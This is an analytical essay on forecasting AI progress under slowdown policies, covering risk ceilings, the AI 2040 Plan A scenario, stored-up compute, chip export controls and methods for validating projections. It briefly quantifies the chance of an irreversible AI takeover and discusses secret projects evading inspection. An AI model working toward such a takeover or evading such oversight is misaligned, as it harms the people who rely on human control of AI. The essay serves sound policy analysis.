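The project prefers to gain time late, when AI is both more dangerous and more useful for safety research. This preference counts against the share rule, although extra time at lower capability levels is worth more if competitors can easily steal or copy the newest models. Starting the share rule before the Automated Coder arrives would postpone that milestone, but it would lengthen the later, riskier stages by less.

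For the long run, the project prefers the ceiling on risk, which would give companies a reason to choose safer methods as well as slower ones. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a limit. In the project's example, developing AI at full speed takes 1.5 years from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Development at that speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which regulation reduces to about 40%. With three companies, the project converts the 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

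The 1% figure works only for a short transition, because three companies that each carry a 1% risk per month reach a combined risk of 40% after 17 months. If the regulation stretched the transition to 30 months, the companies' average monthly risk would have to stay below 0.6% to keep the combined risk to 40%. Assessors would struggle to tell 0.6% from 1%, so a model that caps risk depends on a number nobody can measure well.

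### What the simulations leave out

One of the project's charts shows the share rule staying in force indefinitely, but the project thinks the United States could slow down alone for at most about a year. It estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, and that China would take longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would no longer have their models and methods to copy. Any longer delay in the simulations would require China to slow down too, or the United States to accept losing its lead.

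The simulations also assume that the rule takes effect on time. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post estimated that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, counting legislation, setting up an agency, drafting and public consultation. The project's median dates for the Automated Coder run from 2027 to 2030, so a rule begun in August 2026 would probably take effect too late. Another commenter replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after 11 September 2001. Both can be right, since a law passed in days might still take years to enforce. A modeller could allow for delays by drawing the starting date from a range, which would reduce the policy's average effect.

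Other commenters pointed out that the nine-month rule requires someone to decide when training ends, which is difficult if companies keep adjusting a model after release. New capabilities could also build up in models that nobody has yet used in practice, leaving companies with less feedback on how those models behave. The only current example of auditors with employee-level access is METR at Anthropic, and that arrangement is voluntary.

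### A recommendation in the form of a scenario

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes an international slowdown year by year. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through an agreement called Plan A.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the agreement. The two countries track nearly all AI chips and place them in data centres that each can inspect. Companies continue to train models there, under a limit on capability that the countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make more capable ones safe.

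Plan A combines several of the methods in the first table. It caps capability, and it changes the research equations by making companies publish their research, which the authors expect to weaken the incentive to look for better algorithms. It also sets a path for compute. According to a supplement to the scenario, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's stock of compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then 1.3- to 2-fold a year from 2034 to 2040. The authors want most progress to come from this growth, but they include some algorithmic progress in their model because they think safety research would inevitably produce it.

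The stock of compute grows about 10,000-fold over the decade. Based on the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured on Llama and Qwen, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute would lengthen the time horizon about 65-fold with no improvement in methods. So even if research on algorithms stopped, regulators would have to enforce the ceiling to hold AI at the level of human experts for years.

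The year 2040 is therefore mostly an assumption about when governments lift the ceiling. Alexander writes that the short gap between humans handing some control to AIs in 2040 and the arrival of superintelligence is only for the sake of the story, and that the AIs should have until 2100 if they need that long to be sure superintelligence is safe. *AI 2040* can't be tested by asking whether its equations produce 2040. It is more useful to ask whether the agreement would hold until 2040, and *AI 2040* and Alexander give several relevant estimates.

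| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Existing AI chips that inspectors could locate | 98.5% |
| Time a secret project using the remaining chips would need to become dangerous | More than ten years |
| Chance that a secret project reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI undetected before 2040 | About 10% |
| Chance that the deal collapses or weakens seriously before 2040 | About 50% |

A 50% chance of failure over ten years corresponds to a constant risk of about 7% a year. At that rate, a fifty-year agreement would have a 3% chance of surviving, which helps explain why the authors don't recommend a much longer pause. Alexander cites as precedents the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023.

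The estimate for secret projects depends on whether compute or researchers drive progress, which past data don't settle. The authors expect a secret project to progress slowly because it would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the deal. But if researchers drive progress, a small project with good staff and access to published research could advance much faster, and the 10% estimate would be too low. The authors would reply that such a project would also have to stay hidden, and they expect inspection to improve during the 2030s.

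All these estimates assume that governments adopt the plan. If the risks of collapse and of a successful secret project are independent, the deal has a 45% chance of avoiding both (0.5 × 0.9). The chance that events roughly follow the scenario is lower, because governments may never adopt the plan. That isn't a reason to stop recommending it, just as a low chance that a patient will quit smoking isn't a reason to stop advising it.

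### Hopes and predictions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the project paid to criticise drafts of *AI 2040*, argues that it is an "optimistic forecast", which he distinguishes from both a forecast and a set of recommendations. He says readers can't tell which events the authors want, which they merely expect, and which they include for realism. His main example is the handover to AIs in 2040, which could be the best outcome the authors can imagine or the best they consider politically possible. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover. He recommended removing every date after the start of the deal, because the pace should depend on things nobody can predict, such as progress in safety research.

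Thomas Larsen, a co-author, replied that a supplement explains which parts are aspirational and which are realistic. Zvi Mowshowitz defended the dates, arguing that a scenario without them would draw even more criticism.

Alexander says the story's rule is that America makes only good decisions while everyone else behaves realistically, including by trying to cheat. American policy is therefore the intervention, and other countries' reactions are predictions. This is a sensible way to examine a plan, and it answers part of Ngo's objection. But the intervention is a long series of good decisions by several presidents over more than a decade. If each of ten decisions had an 80% chance of going well, independently of the others, all ten would go well only 11% of the time. A plan that needs all of them to go well is much less attractive than one that survives a few mistakes. Readers can't tell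 from the main story which kind Plan A is, because America makes no mistakes in it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar complaint about the Consortium, the group of governments that runs the agreement. The scenario contains no procedure for settling disputes about which research to ban. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping shout at each other until they agree. The critic can't tell whether the Consortium's good judgement is a forecast or a hope, and doubts that either country would join without knowing how disputes would be settled. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better structure, and that even loose bargaining would improve on the present situation. That is a reasonable defence of the plan, but it leaves a gap in the projection, because nobody can project how fast the Consortium would raise the ceiling without knowing how it would make decisions.

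Ngo also disputes the baseline. He expects AI to gain power gradually over ten to twenty years, and control over it to become about as important as control over the American or Chinese military is now. If he is right, much of the ten-year delay in the scenario would have happened without the deal. Kokotajlo denies that the authors accepted rapid progress uncritically. He points to his published predictions since 2021 and to AI companies' revenue, which has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted.

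### Stored-up compute

A slowdown can also make later progress faster. Tom Davidson makes this objection to Plan A in the Forethought essay. The deal restrains algorithms while companies keep adding chips, so if it breaks down, everyone can suddenly use far more compute for AI research than they had when the deal began. Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that the Consortium had forbidden them to use.

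Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

speed-up = 5^n, where compute has grown 10^n-fold

The last column of the table assumes that 5% of a year's research consists of steps that more compute can't shorten, a complication he leaves out.

| Year the deal fails | Growth in compute since 2030 | Speed-up | A year of progress takes | The same, if 5% can't be shortened |
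|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100-fold | 25 | 15 days | 32 days |
| 2040 | About 10,000-fold | 625 | 14 hours | 19 days |

The factor of five is plausible for a single tenfold increase. METR's equation gives 4.8 with the middle of Kwa's ranges, but this agreement is weak evidence because Kwa took some of his inputs from other models. It is much less certain that the factor can be applied four times in a row. In the discussion of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, one reader objected that compute isn't the only input to progress. If a result takes a week to arrive, researchers have to wait for it however many chips they own. This is Amdahl's law again, and it makes the 14-hour figure hard to believe. The objection weakens Davidson's argument less, because governments could hardly respond to a year's progress in 19 days either.

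*AI 2040* acknowledges the problem and proposes deterrence. Each country would place its data centres where the other could destroy them, and would lose them if it broke the agreement. Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres too, together with much of an economy that by then depended on them. It would be tempted to race instead. The chance of a breakdown and the damage it would do therefore both change as the deal goes on. A model that multiplied a fixed 50% chance of breakdown by a fixed level of harm would miss that a late failure is worse than an early one.

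Davidson proposes the opposite arrangement, at least at first. Governments would stop the construction of chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. If this proved dangerous, they could switch to adding compute, whereas governments that started with compute would have to destroy valuable data centres to switch to algorithms. The weakness of Davidson's arrangement is that algorithms spread to secret projects more easily than chips do. To limit this, he suggests favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale, which would be easier if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest past gains came from such algorithms. He also accepts that progress through compute is probably safer, since companies could use large models whose reasoning people can read. He isn't sure which arrangement is better overall, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A.

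How much risk the stored-up compute adds depends on what would happen without it. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, the plan could create a new danger.

The problem is smaller for a short domestic slowdown. If compute grows 2.6-fold during a one-year pause, the same formula makes later progress about twice as fast. Progress that would otherwise have taken a year would then take about six months, so the net delay would be about six months, or half the length of the pause.

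### Could governments hold progress back for ten years?

Some critics think the deal would fail even if every government kept to it. One argued that millions of AIs at the level of top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, regardless of the regulations. The authors replied that legal research would be public and closely regulated, and that a secret project would struggle to use the legal AIs without inspectors noticing. They pointed to their 10% estimate for secret projects, and said the collapse of the deal was the larger risk.

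Another critic, in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. He imagines an American regulator with 200 staff who receive vague warnings that an Indian model has become suspiciously capable. By the time they arrange a meeting with their Indian counterparts, companies elsewhere have copied the method. He would rather control chips, chip factories and the machines that make advanced chips, because these are physical objects that governments can find and count.

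If he is right about the factor of two, threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency would become 1.7-fold, which still multiplies efficiency by about 240 over ten years. With 10,000 times as much compute, effective compute would grow about 2.4 million-fold. That is slightly more than Kwa's model requires for AI to go from its January 2026 level to 99% automation of AI research, and the deal starts from a much higher level in 2030. To maintain the ceiling, regulators would have to block companies' use of nearly all of this potential.

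The authors agree that dismantling the chip supply might be as good as Plan A or better, but they worry that a secret project would matter more in a world with few chips, because it would have fewer competitors. They estimate that such a project might improve algorithms 10- to 100-fold between 2030 and 2040 while negotiations dragged on. The critic expects spies to find most secret projects, and thinks that countries that had destroyed their own chip factories would be serious about stopping them. A reader reported that one member of the project had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation, and not just from compulsory publication. The competence of regulators is therefore one of the most important inputs to the projection, but none of the equations includes it.

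### Scenarios without probabilities

Other groups write several scenarios and don't say how likely each one is. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, wrote five for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, to inform decisions under deep uncertainty. They consulted experts and used morphological analysis, in which analysts list the main uncertain factors and several possible values for each, then look for combinations that make sense together. In the web edition, each scenario has a list of assumptions and two endings. In one scenario, "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits and remains useful only for narrow purposes.

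The five scenarios include an AI plateau, which *AI 2040* leaves out of its main story. If a plateau is near, a treaty that puts every data centre under foreign inspection imposes a heavy burden for little benefit. A policymaker can look for a proposal that does reasonably well in all five scenarios. A rule that does nothing unless AI accelerates, such as the nine-month limit, would probably do better on this test than one that immediately redirects most of the industry's compute.

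The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six uncertainties, including how quickly AI improves, into five stories. It deliberately leaves out any intervention by the British government, so officials can use each story as a baseline, add a policy and ask what would change. *AI 2040*, by contrast, mainly describes the path with the policy in place.

Such scenario sets can't be used to estimate how many months a policy would gain, because they contain no equations linking compute to capability. They can't produce a forecast either, because five scenarios cover few of the possible combinations. Six uncertainties with only three values each would give 729. The British scenarios may also overlap, since their writers expect the real future to contain elements of each and perhaps move from one to another. Giving each scenario a 20% chance would therefore be a mistake, although readers who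 see five side by side may do so without noticing.

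## How can a projection be checked if its condition never comes about?

If governments never cap compute, nobody can compare a projection of AI under a cap with the outcome. Modellers can still test parts of it by scoring the same model on conditions that did come about, correcting an old projection for inputs that turned out wrong, or looking at a similar policy that a government has already adopted. Epidemiologists and climate scientists have useful experience with the first two methods.

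### Scoring a projection while its assumptions hold

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round had four scenarios, usually the four combinations of high and low values for two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads. Four to nine teams per round projected weekly cases, hospitalisations and deaths for the next 3 to 12 months, for individual states and the whole country. Altogether they made nearly 1.8 million projections.

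Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared these projections with what happened. A projection can miss because its scenario assumed the wrong vaccine uptake, or because the model calculated the wrong epidemic from the right uptake. Two errors can also cancel out, so a close match doesn't prove that the model is good. The evaluators separated wrong assumptions from wrong models in four steps:

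1. They compared the assumptions with later data. The 14 rounds had 28 uncertain factors, and the evaluators found usable data for 19. In 14 of those, the true value lay between the scenarios' low and high values, for most of the period or at its end.
2. They dropped every week after a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated reached half of US infections. This removed 79 of 400 projected weeks.
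3. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenario closest to reality, or two scenarios if the data couldn't decide between them.
4. They scored the models only on what was left, which was 31% of all combinations of scenario and week.

Unanticipated variants made the scenarios in half of the rounds obsolete. Scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, although some rounds were meant to cover a year.

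The table gives the scores for the Hub's combined projection. The error score penalises both missing the outcome and giving very wide intervals.

| | Cases | Hospitalisations | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the combined 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| The same for a typical single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

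The projections were clearly better than assuming that nothing would change. They were worse than the four-week forecasts, but those mostly had much newer data. Howerton and colleagues describe the coverage of the intervals as near its target, which seems generous. About 21% of outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals, rather than the expected 5%, even though the evaluators had removed the weeks with clearly wrong assumptions. The models were also poor at predicting turning points, and predicted only 24% of the periods in which numbers rose.

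The Delta variant shows why it helps to separate the two kinds of error. In two rounds in 2021, the Hub's scenarios had Delta's transmissibility in the right range, but the models missed the timing and size of the wave, so better assumptions about transmissibility would not have fixed the projections. The evaluators suggest that protection from vaccines faded faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer.

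If the models worked well, their projections should have scored best for the most realistic scenarios in the weeks before any surprise variant. They did so in only 24 of the 42 combinations of round and outcome. In the others, projections scored at least as well for less realistic scenarios or for the weeks discarded because of a surprise variant, so they were sometimes accurate even though their assumptions were wrong.

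The method has a serious limitation for anyone choosing a policy, because it scores only the scenario that came closest to happening. One round projected the epidemic with and without childhood vaccination. The projected benefit was the difference between the two, but only one could occur. A model could be accurate about the epidemic with vaccination and still be badly wrong about the epidemic without it. Howerton and colleagues point out that decisions about an intervention depend on the difference between the scenarios, but they don't try to assess it. They also had no good data on how far people complied with measures such as distancing, so they treated all the scenarios about those measures as realistic.

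AI forecasters can use the same method, but they have much less data. The Hub's evaluators had weekly results from every state, while only a few record-setting AI models come out each year. AI forecasters may also have to wait years for results from the period that matters. For example, they can so far test the compute-slowdown study by Whitfill and colleagues only on the years before its slowdown begins.

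Forecasters would also need a rule for when an assumption has failed. Howerton and colleagues used a clear threshold, the point at which a new variant caused half of all infections, but they acknowledge that choosing which weeks to evaluate in hindsight could favour the projections. The equivalent for AI might be a new training method or a large change in a company's spending plans. If a forecaster doesn't name these events in advance, she can excuse almost any miss by saying her assumptions no longer held.

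### Correcting old climate projections

Modellers can keep the periods in which the assumptions were wrong, replace those assumptions with what happened, and see whether the model then gives the right answer. Howerton and colleagues recommend this as a further test. Climate scientists had already done something very similar.

A climate projection combines an assumption about future emissions with a model of how temperature responds to them. Climate scientists express the effect of emissions as forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, against temperatures up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming.

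They then corrected for wrong assumptions about forcing. They didn't have to run the old models again, because warming is roughly proportional to forcing when forcing changes gradually. For each projection and for the real climate, they calculated

implied response = 3.7 × warming / increase in forcing

A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so multiplying the warming per watt by 3.7 gives the warming that would accompany a doubling. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model projected 0.9°C of warming from 1.5 extra watts per square metre, but forcing rose by only 1 watt and the Earth warmed by 0.6°C. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the projection and the observations both imply 2.2°C per doubling, so the error came from the modeller's assumption about emissions rather than from how the model represented the climate.

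On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The correction can also show that a projection matched observations by luck. Several models from the 1970s responded too strongly because they left out the time the oceans take to warm up, but they also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, so the two errors partly cancelled. One of these models, from 1970, passed the simple temperature test but failed the corrected one.

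The correction worked worst for a projection with a strong intervention. In 1988 James Hansen and colleagues ran one model with three emissions scenarios. Two projected too much warming but passed once Hausfather and colleagues had corrected for forcing. The third, which assumed drastic emissions cuts and roughly constant forcing after 2000, failed. The implied response should have been the same in all three, since they came from the same model. But temperature keeps rising for some time after forcing levels off, because the oceans are still warming. Dividing the change in temperature by the change in forcing therefore overstates the response in the third scenario.

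A compute freeze would cause the same difficulty. In the equations of the compute-slowdown study, algorithms keep improving for years after compute stops growing. A forecaster who divided horizon growth by compute growth during a freeze would be dividing by zero. Even if the ratio had been steady while compute was growing, she couldn't use it to work out how long the remaining progress would last.

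### Bio Anchors and Davidson's takeoff model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, which people usually call Bio Anchors. AGI here means AI that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. As Davidson explains, the core of the forecast has three parts:

- the compute needed to train AGI with 2020 algorithms
- the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement
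- the rate at which the largest training run grows

AGI arrives when the amount of computation used in a training run, which is growing, reaches the amount required, which is falling. Nobody knew the required amount, so Cotra took a weighted average of several estimates based on biology. Some started from the computing power of the human brain, and one from all the computation animal brains performed during evolution.

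Tom Davidson extended the model in 2023 in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. In his version, spending on research determines how fast algorithms and chips improve, and AI speeds up that research before it reaches AGI. His median estimate was that AGI would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He also estimated that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. In the median case, AI would cross that gap in three years.

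Davidson's changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why both forecasts now look too late. In 2025 John Crox compared both models' inputs with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020.

| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
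| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the expected growth in effective compute divided by the expected growth in efficiency.)

Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of compute fairly accurately. About three-quarters of the error, on a log scale, came from algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, equivalent to 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed slower progress towards AGI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching the 2012 system was an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

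A small error in a growth rate becomes large over many years. Suppose AGI needs ten orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best AI has today:

years needed = 10 / log₁₀(growth per year)

At 3.6-fold growth a year this takes 18 years, and at 10.7-fold growth it takes 9.7 years. With a 2020 start, AGI would arrive in 2038 at the slower rate or around the end of 2029 at the faster one.

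Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got a date of about 2030. Astral Codex Ten considers this encouraging, since correcting the model's estimates of growth in compute and algorithms was apparently enough to make a forecast from the early 2020s look reasonable today.

The rerun's date of about 2030 depends only partly on the new growth rates. With those rates alone, Crox's version of the model reached full automation in late 2034. To get the earlier date, he also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He estimated that the AI of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which suggested that full automation was closer than Davidson had thought. The cut is equivalent to 3.6 years of growth at 10.7-fold a year. The 2.5% is mostly a judgement, and Crox thought that anything from 1 to 10% was plausible.

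Even a rerun that changed only the growth rates would confirm the arithmetic but not the assumption about how much compute AGI needs. Hausfather and colleagues could compare the corrected projections with measured temperatures, but nobody can yet compare a corrected AGI date with the arrival of AGI. The date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect, though they could be wrong too. If AGI needs 1,000 times more compute than Crox assumed, the date would be almost three years later at the same growth rate, and the data on growth since 2020 would be the same.

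The corrected inputs are also less reliable than those in climate science. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air independently of temperature, but forecasters often infer algorithmic progress from how capable AI models are for their compute, so this input already contains some of the outcome they are trying to predict. If outsiders overestimated the training compute of recent models, as Anthropic's disclosures suggest, the 3.6 in the table may be too high and the 3.0 too low.

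Correcting a model's inputs can't account for something the model leaves out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued against Bio Anchors partly because he expected a new way of building AI to make its calculations irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, this hasn't happened, and the 2024 switch to models that use extra compute while answering was a kink in the trend rather than a new paradigm. That seems right for effective compute, but Bio Anchors has no setting for this change, so rerunning it couldn't have accounted for the change, however important it had turned out to be.

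One of Davidson's estimates could be proved wrong before AGI arrives. He estimates that effective compute must grow 10,000-fold to take AI from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that would take just under four years. If effective compute grew far more than 10,000-fold after AI reached 20%, and AI still couldn't do the rest, his estimate would be too low. But it's hard to tell when AI has reached 20%. Davidson counts tasks that AI could readily do, and companies may take years to start using AI for them, so employment statistics won't settle it. The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* also tests intermediate steps, but it can't yet test the scenario's later ones.

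### Export controls as a test

Governments have already restricted some developers' compute. In October 2022 the United States banned the export of its most advanced AI chips to China, along with equipment for making them. A year later it extended the ban to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the original rules, but about 100,000 of those had reached Chinese companies by then.

In March 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, projected what the controls would do. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) assumes that Chinese companies can never buy chips better than those of 2020, while the computing speed that everyone else gets per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. A Chinese company that wants to match an American training run has to buy more of the old chips, and its costs rise by a factor of

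cost penalty = 2^((year − 2020) / 2.1)

This gives a penalty of nearly four in 2024, five in 2025, seven in 2026 and ten in 2027. CNAS calls its estimate an upper bound because China might learn to make better chips. But CNAS also says the estimate ignores the engineering problems of connecting so many old chips, which would make the true penalty higher, so calling it an upper bound is a little too confident.

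A cost penalty is hard to observe from outside, but people can measure how far Chinese models lag American ones. CNAS estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. If a Chinese company can spend only what the American company originally spent, it has to wait for better algorithms to make up the difference. Offsetting a sevenfold penalty takes just under three doublings, or about 24 months, which fits CNAS's conclusion that restricted companies would be two to three years behind. CNAS also estimates that spending on the largest training runs doubles about every ten months. If the Chinese company's budget grew at that rate too, the gap would shrink to about 13 months.

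Several organisations measured the gap in 2026. Inc. Russia (2026) reports an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports one by Bloomberg Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives figures from Mozilla, Epoch AI and the testing company Artificial Analysis.

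| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading American models | About 8 months |
| Mozilla, September | Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, and the frontier | 3–6 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October | Best Chinese and American scores on the LiveBench test | 3% |
| Epoch AI, by November | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, November | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |

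All the gaps measured in months are below 13, and so well below 24. The last two scores show how much the size of the gap depends on the test. DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 points on LiveBench, close to the 83.4 for Anthropic's, while the best Chinese model was 28% behind on Artificial Analysis's index a month later. Newer American models and changes to the index explain some of the difference, and scores on an easier test tend to bunch near the top.

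The small gap doesn't refute CNAS's projection, because it assumed controls that worked perfectly, and the actual controls didn't. CNAS warned that smugglers were bringing banned chips into China and that Chinese companies could rent such chips from foreign cloud providers, and both continued. Tom's Hardware calls it an open secret that data centres elsewhere in Asia have rented computing power to Chinese companies. So this projection's condition hasn't come about either, even though the controls were introduced.

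Chinese companies may also have caught up through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Many people in the industry think Chinese companies have relied on it heavily, though several leading ones deny this. Distillation lets a company reach a given capability with less compute of its own, and CNAS's formula has no term for it. If distillation explains much of the small gap, even perfectly enforced chip controls could cause a shorter delay than CNAS projected.

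Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea credits Chinese researchers with getting more out of domestic chips, and the narrowing gap has led people to question whether the controls are useful. But the effect of the controls is the difference between today's gap and the gap without them, and nobody has observed the second one. The controls account for the whole gap if Chinese companies would otherwise be level with American ones, but they have achieved very little if those companies would be six months behind anyway. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that advanced chips and memory are still the main constraint on Chinese AI, and that shortages leave its researchers less free to try new ideas. This suggests that the controls matter, but doesn't show how much.

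The effect of a change in the rules can be more informative than the rules' overall result. In late 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the rules for data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Reuters reported that Zhipu, the developer of GLM, had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, that would be some evidence that the rental loophole had kept the gap small.

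Unfortunately, American companies were making distillation harder at the same time. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such measures. Tom's Hardware expects the gap could grow to nine months if these measures hold Chinese companies back further. Because both changes are happening together, researchers can't tell from the size of the gap which one caused it. Past data on compute and research staff have the same problem. Comparing companies might help, since Zhipu seems to depend more on rented Nvidia chips than DeepSeek, which is moving to Huawei's. The new rental rules should therefore hurt Zhipu more. But two companies are a very small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

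Export controls are also an imperfect guide to an international compute cap. Chinese companies can study, copy and distil American models because American companies keep building better ones. Under a cap that applied to everyone, no company would be ahead for others to copy. A forecaster who treated the gap of about six months between Chinese and American models as the effect of losing access to chips would probably underestimate the effect of a worldwide cap.

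### Which assumptions matter most?

Some checks need no new data. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes the inputs and sees how much the result moves. This shows which errors would matter, but not whether the model is right.

The simple calculation for Bio Anchors gives these results. The columns are growth in effective compute per year.

| Orders of magnitude needed | 3.6 times | 6 times | 10.7 times |
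|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 years | 10 years | 8 years |
| 10 | 18 years | 13 years | 10 years |
| 12 | 22 years | 15 years | 12 years |

Much of the criticism of Bio Anchors focused on its biological estimates. In this table, an error of a factor of 100 in the compute requirement moves the date by two to four years, while using a growth rate of 3.6 instead of 10.7 moves it by six to ten years. The same error in the requirement moves the date by twice as many years at the slower growth rate.

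Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers a tool for changing them, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that this was probably because the model used single values, instead of ranges, for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. As a result, no run included a world in which algorithms improved threefold a year. The blogger Nostalgebraist had similarly noticed that a complicated model could depend almost entirely on one or two rough guesses.

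Ranges help only if they are wide enough. Cotra knew her estimate of algorithmic progress was weak, but she might still have chosen a range, such as 1.2 to 1.8, that excluded the value Epoch AI later found. A modeller can guard against this by asking how wrong an input would have to be to change the decision, then looking for evidence that it could be that wrong.

Some results are more sensitive than others within the same model. Davidson gives probabilities for how long AI would take to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, depending on how much compute AGI requires.

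| Time from 20% to 100% | Requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP | Requirement of 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If AGI needs less compute, it comes sooner, and there is also less time to react once AI starts automating the economy. An official who looked only at the arrival date would miss the shorter reaction time.

The modeller should test how the inputs change a policy's effect as well as the baseline, because an input can matter much more for one than for the other. In METR's model, for example, labour's share of the returns to research has a large influence on the policy's effect but hardly any on the baseline, so a sensitivity analysis of the baseline alone would miss its importance.

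### When models agree

A sensitivity analysis changes the numbers in a model but keeps its equations. Modellers can test how much the equations matter by giving several models the same scenario and comparing the results. The Scenario Modeling Hub did this in every round. Its combined projection ranked among the three best in 39 of 42 comparisons, and it came first more often than any single model.

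The Hub combined the models by averaging the probabilities they gave to each possible number of hospitalisations, after removing the most extreme probabilities. This keeps the possibilities from each model and produces a wide interval when their projections differ. If one model projects about 10,000 hospitalisations and another about 50,000, averaging the two estimates would give 30,000, which is unlikely under either model.

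Modellers can also use disagreement to decide what to study next. In one round, the Hub told every team how long immunity lasted on average and how low it could fall, but let them choose exactly how it waned. Some models were very sensitive to that choice, and the projections differed widely. AI forecasters could similarly give the AI Futures Model, *GATE* and METR's model the same compute cap and compare the delays. If the models gave similar dates without the cap but very different delays with it, it would be worth investigating why.

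Agreement between models is much harder to interpret, because they often share assumptions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model and *GATE* both took their compute requirement for AGI from the method in Bio Anchors. *GATE* also represents automation in a similar way to Davidson's model, and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces Davidson's approach to Bio Anchors and to earlier economic models of automation. If the comparison with biology in Bio Anchors is misleading, all three models could give similar dates and be wrong.

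A simple calculation shows how deceptive this can be. Suppose four models forecast the date of AGI. An assumption that they share puts all of them off by the same amount, typically five years. Each model also has its own independent error of typically three years. Averaging the four halves the independent error to 1.5 years but does nothing about the shared one, so the average is typically off by

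√(5² + 1.5²) ≈ 5.2 years

A single model would be off by 5.8 years, so adding the other three improves the estimate very little. But the differences between the four dates reflect only the models' independent errors. The dates differ by about three years, so someone who saw only them might conclude that their average is accurate to within 1.5 years.

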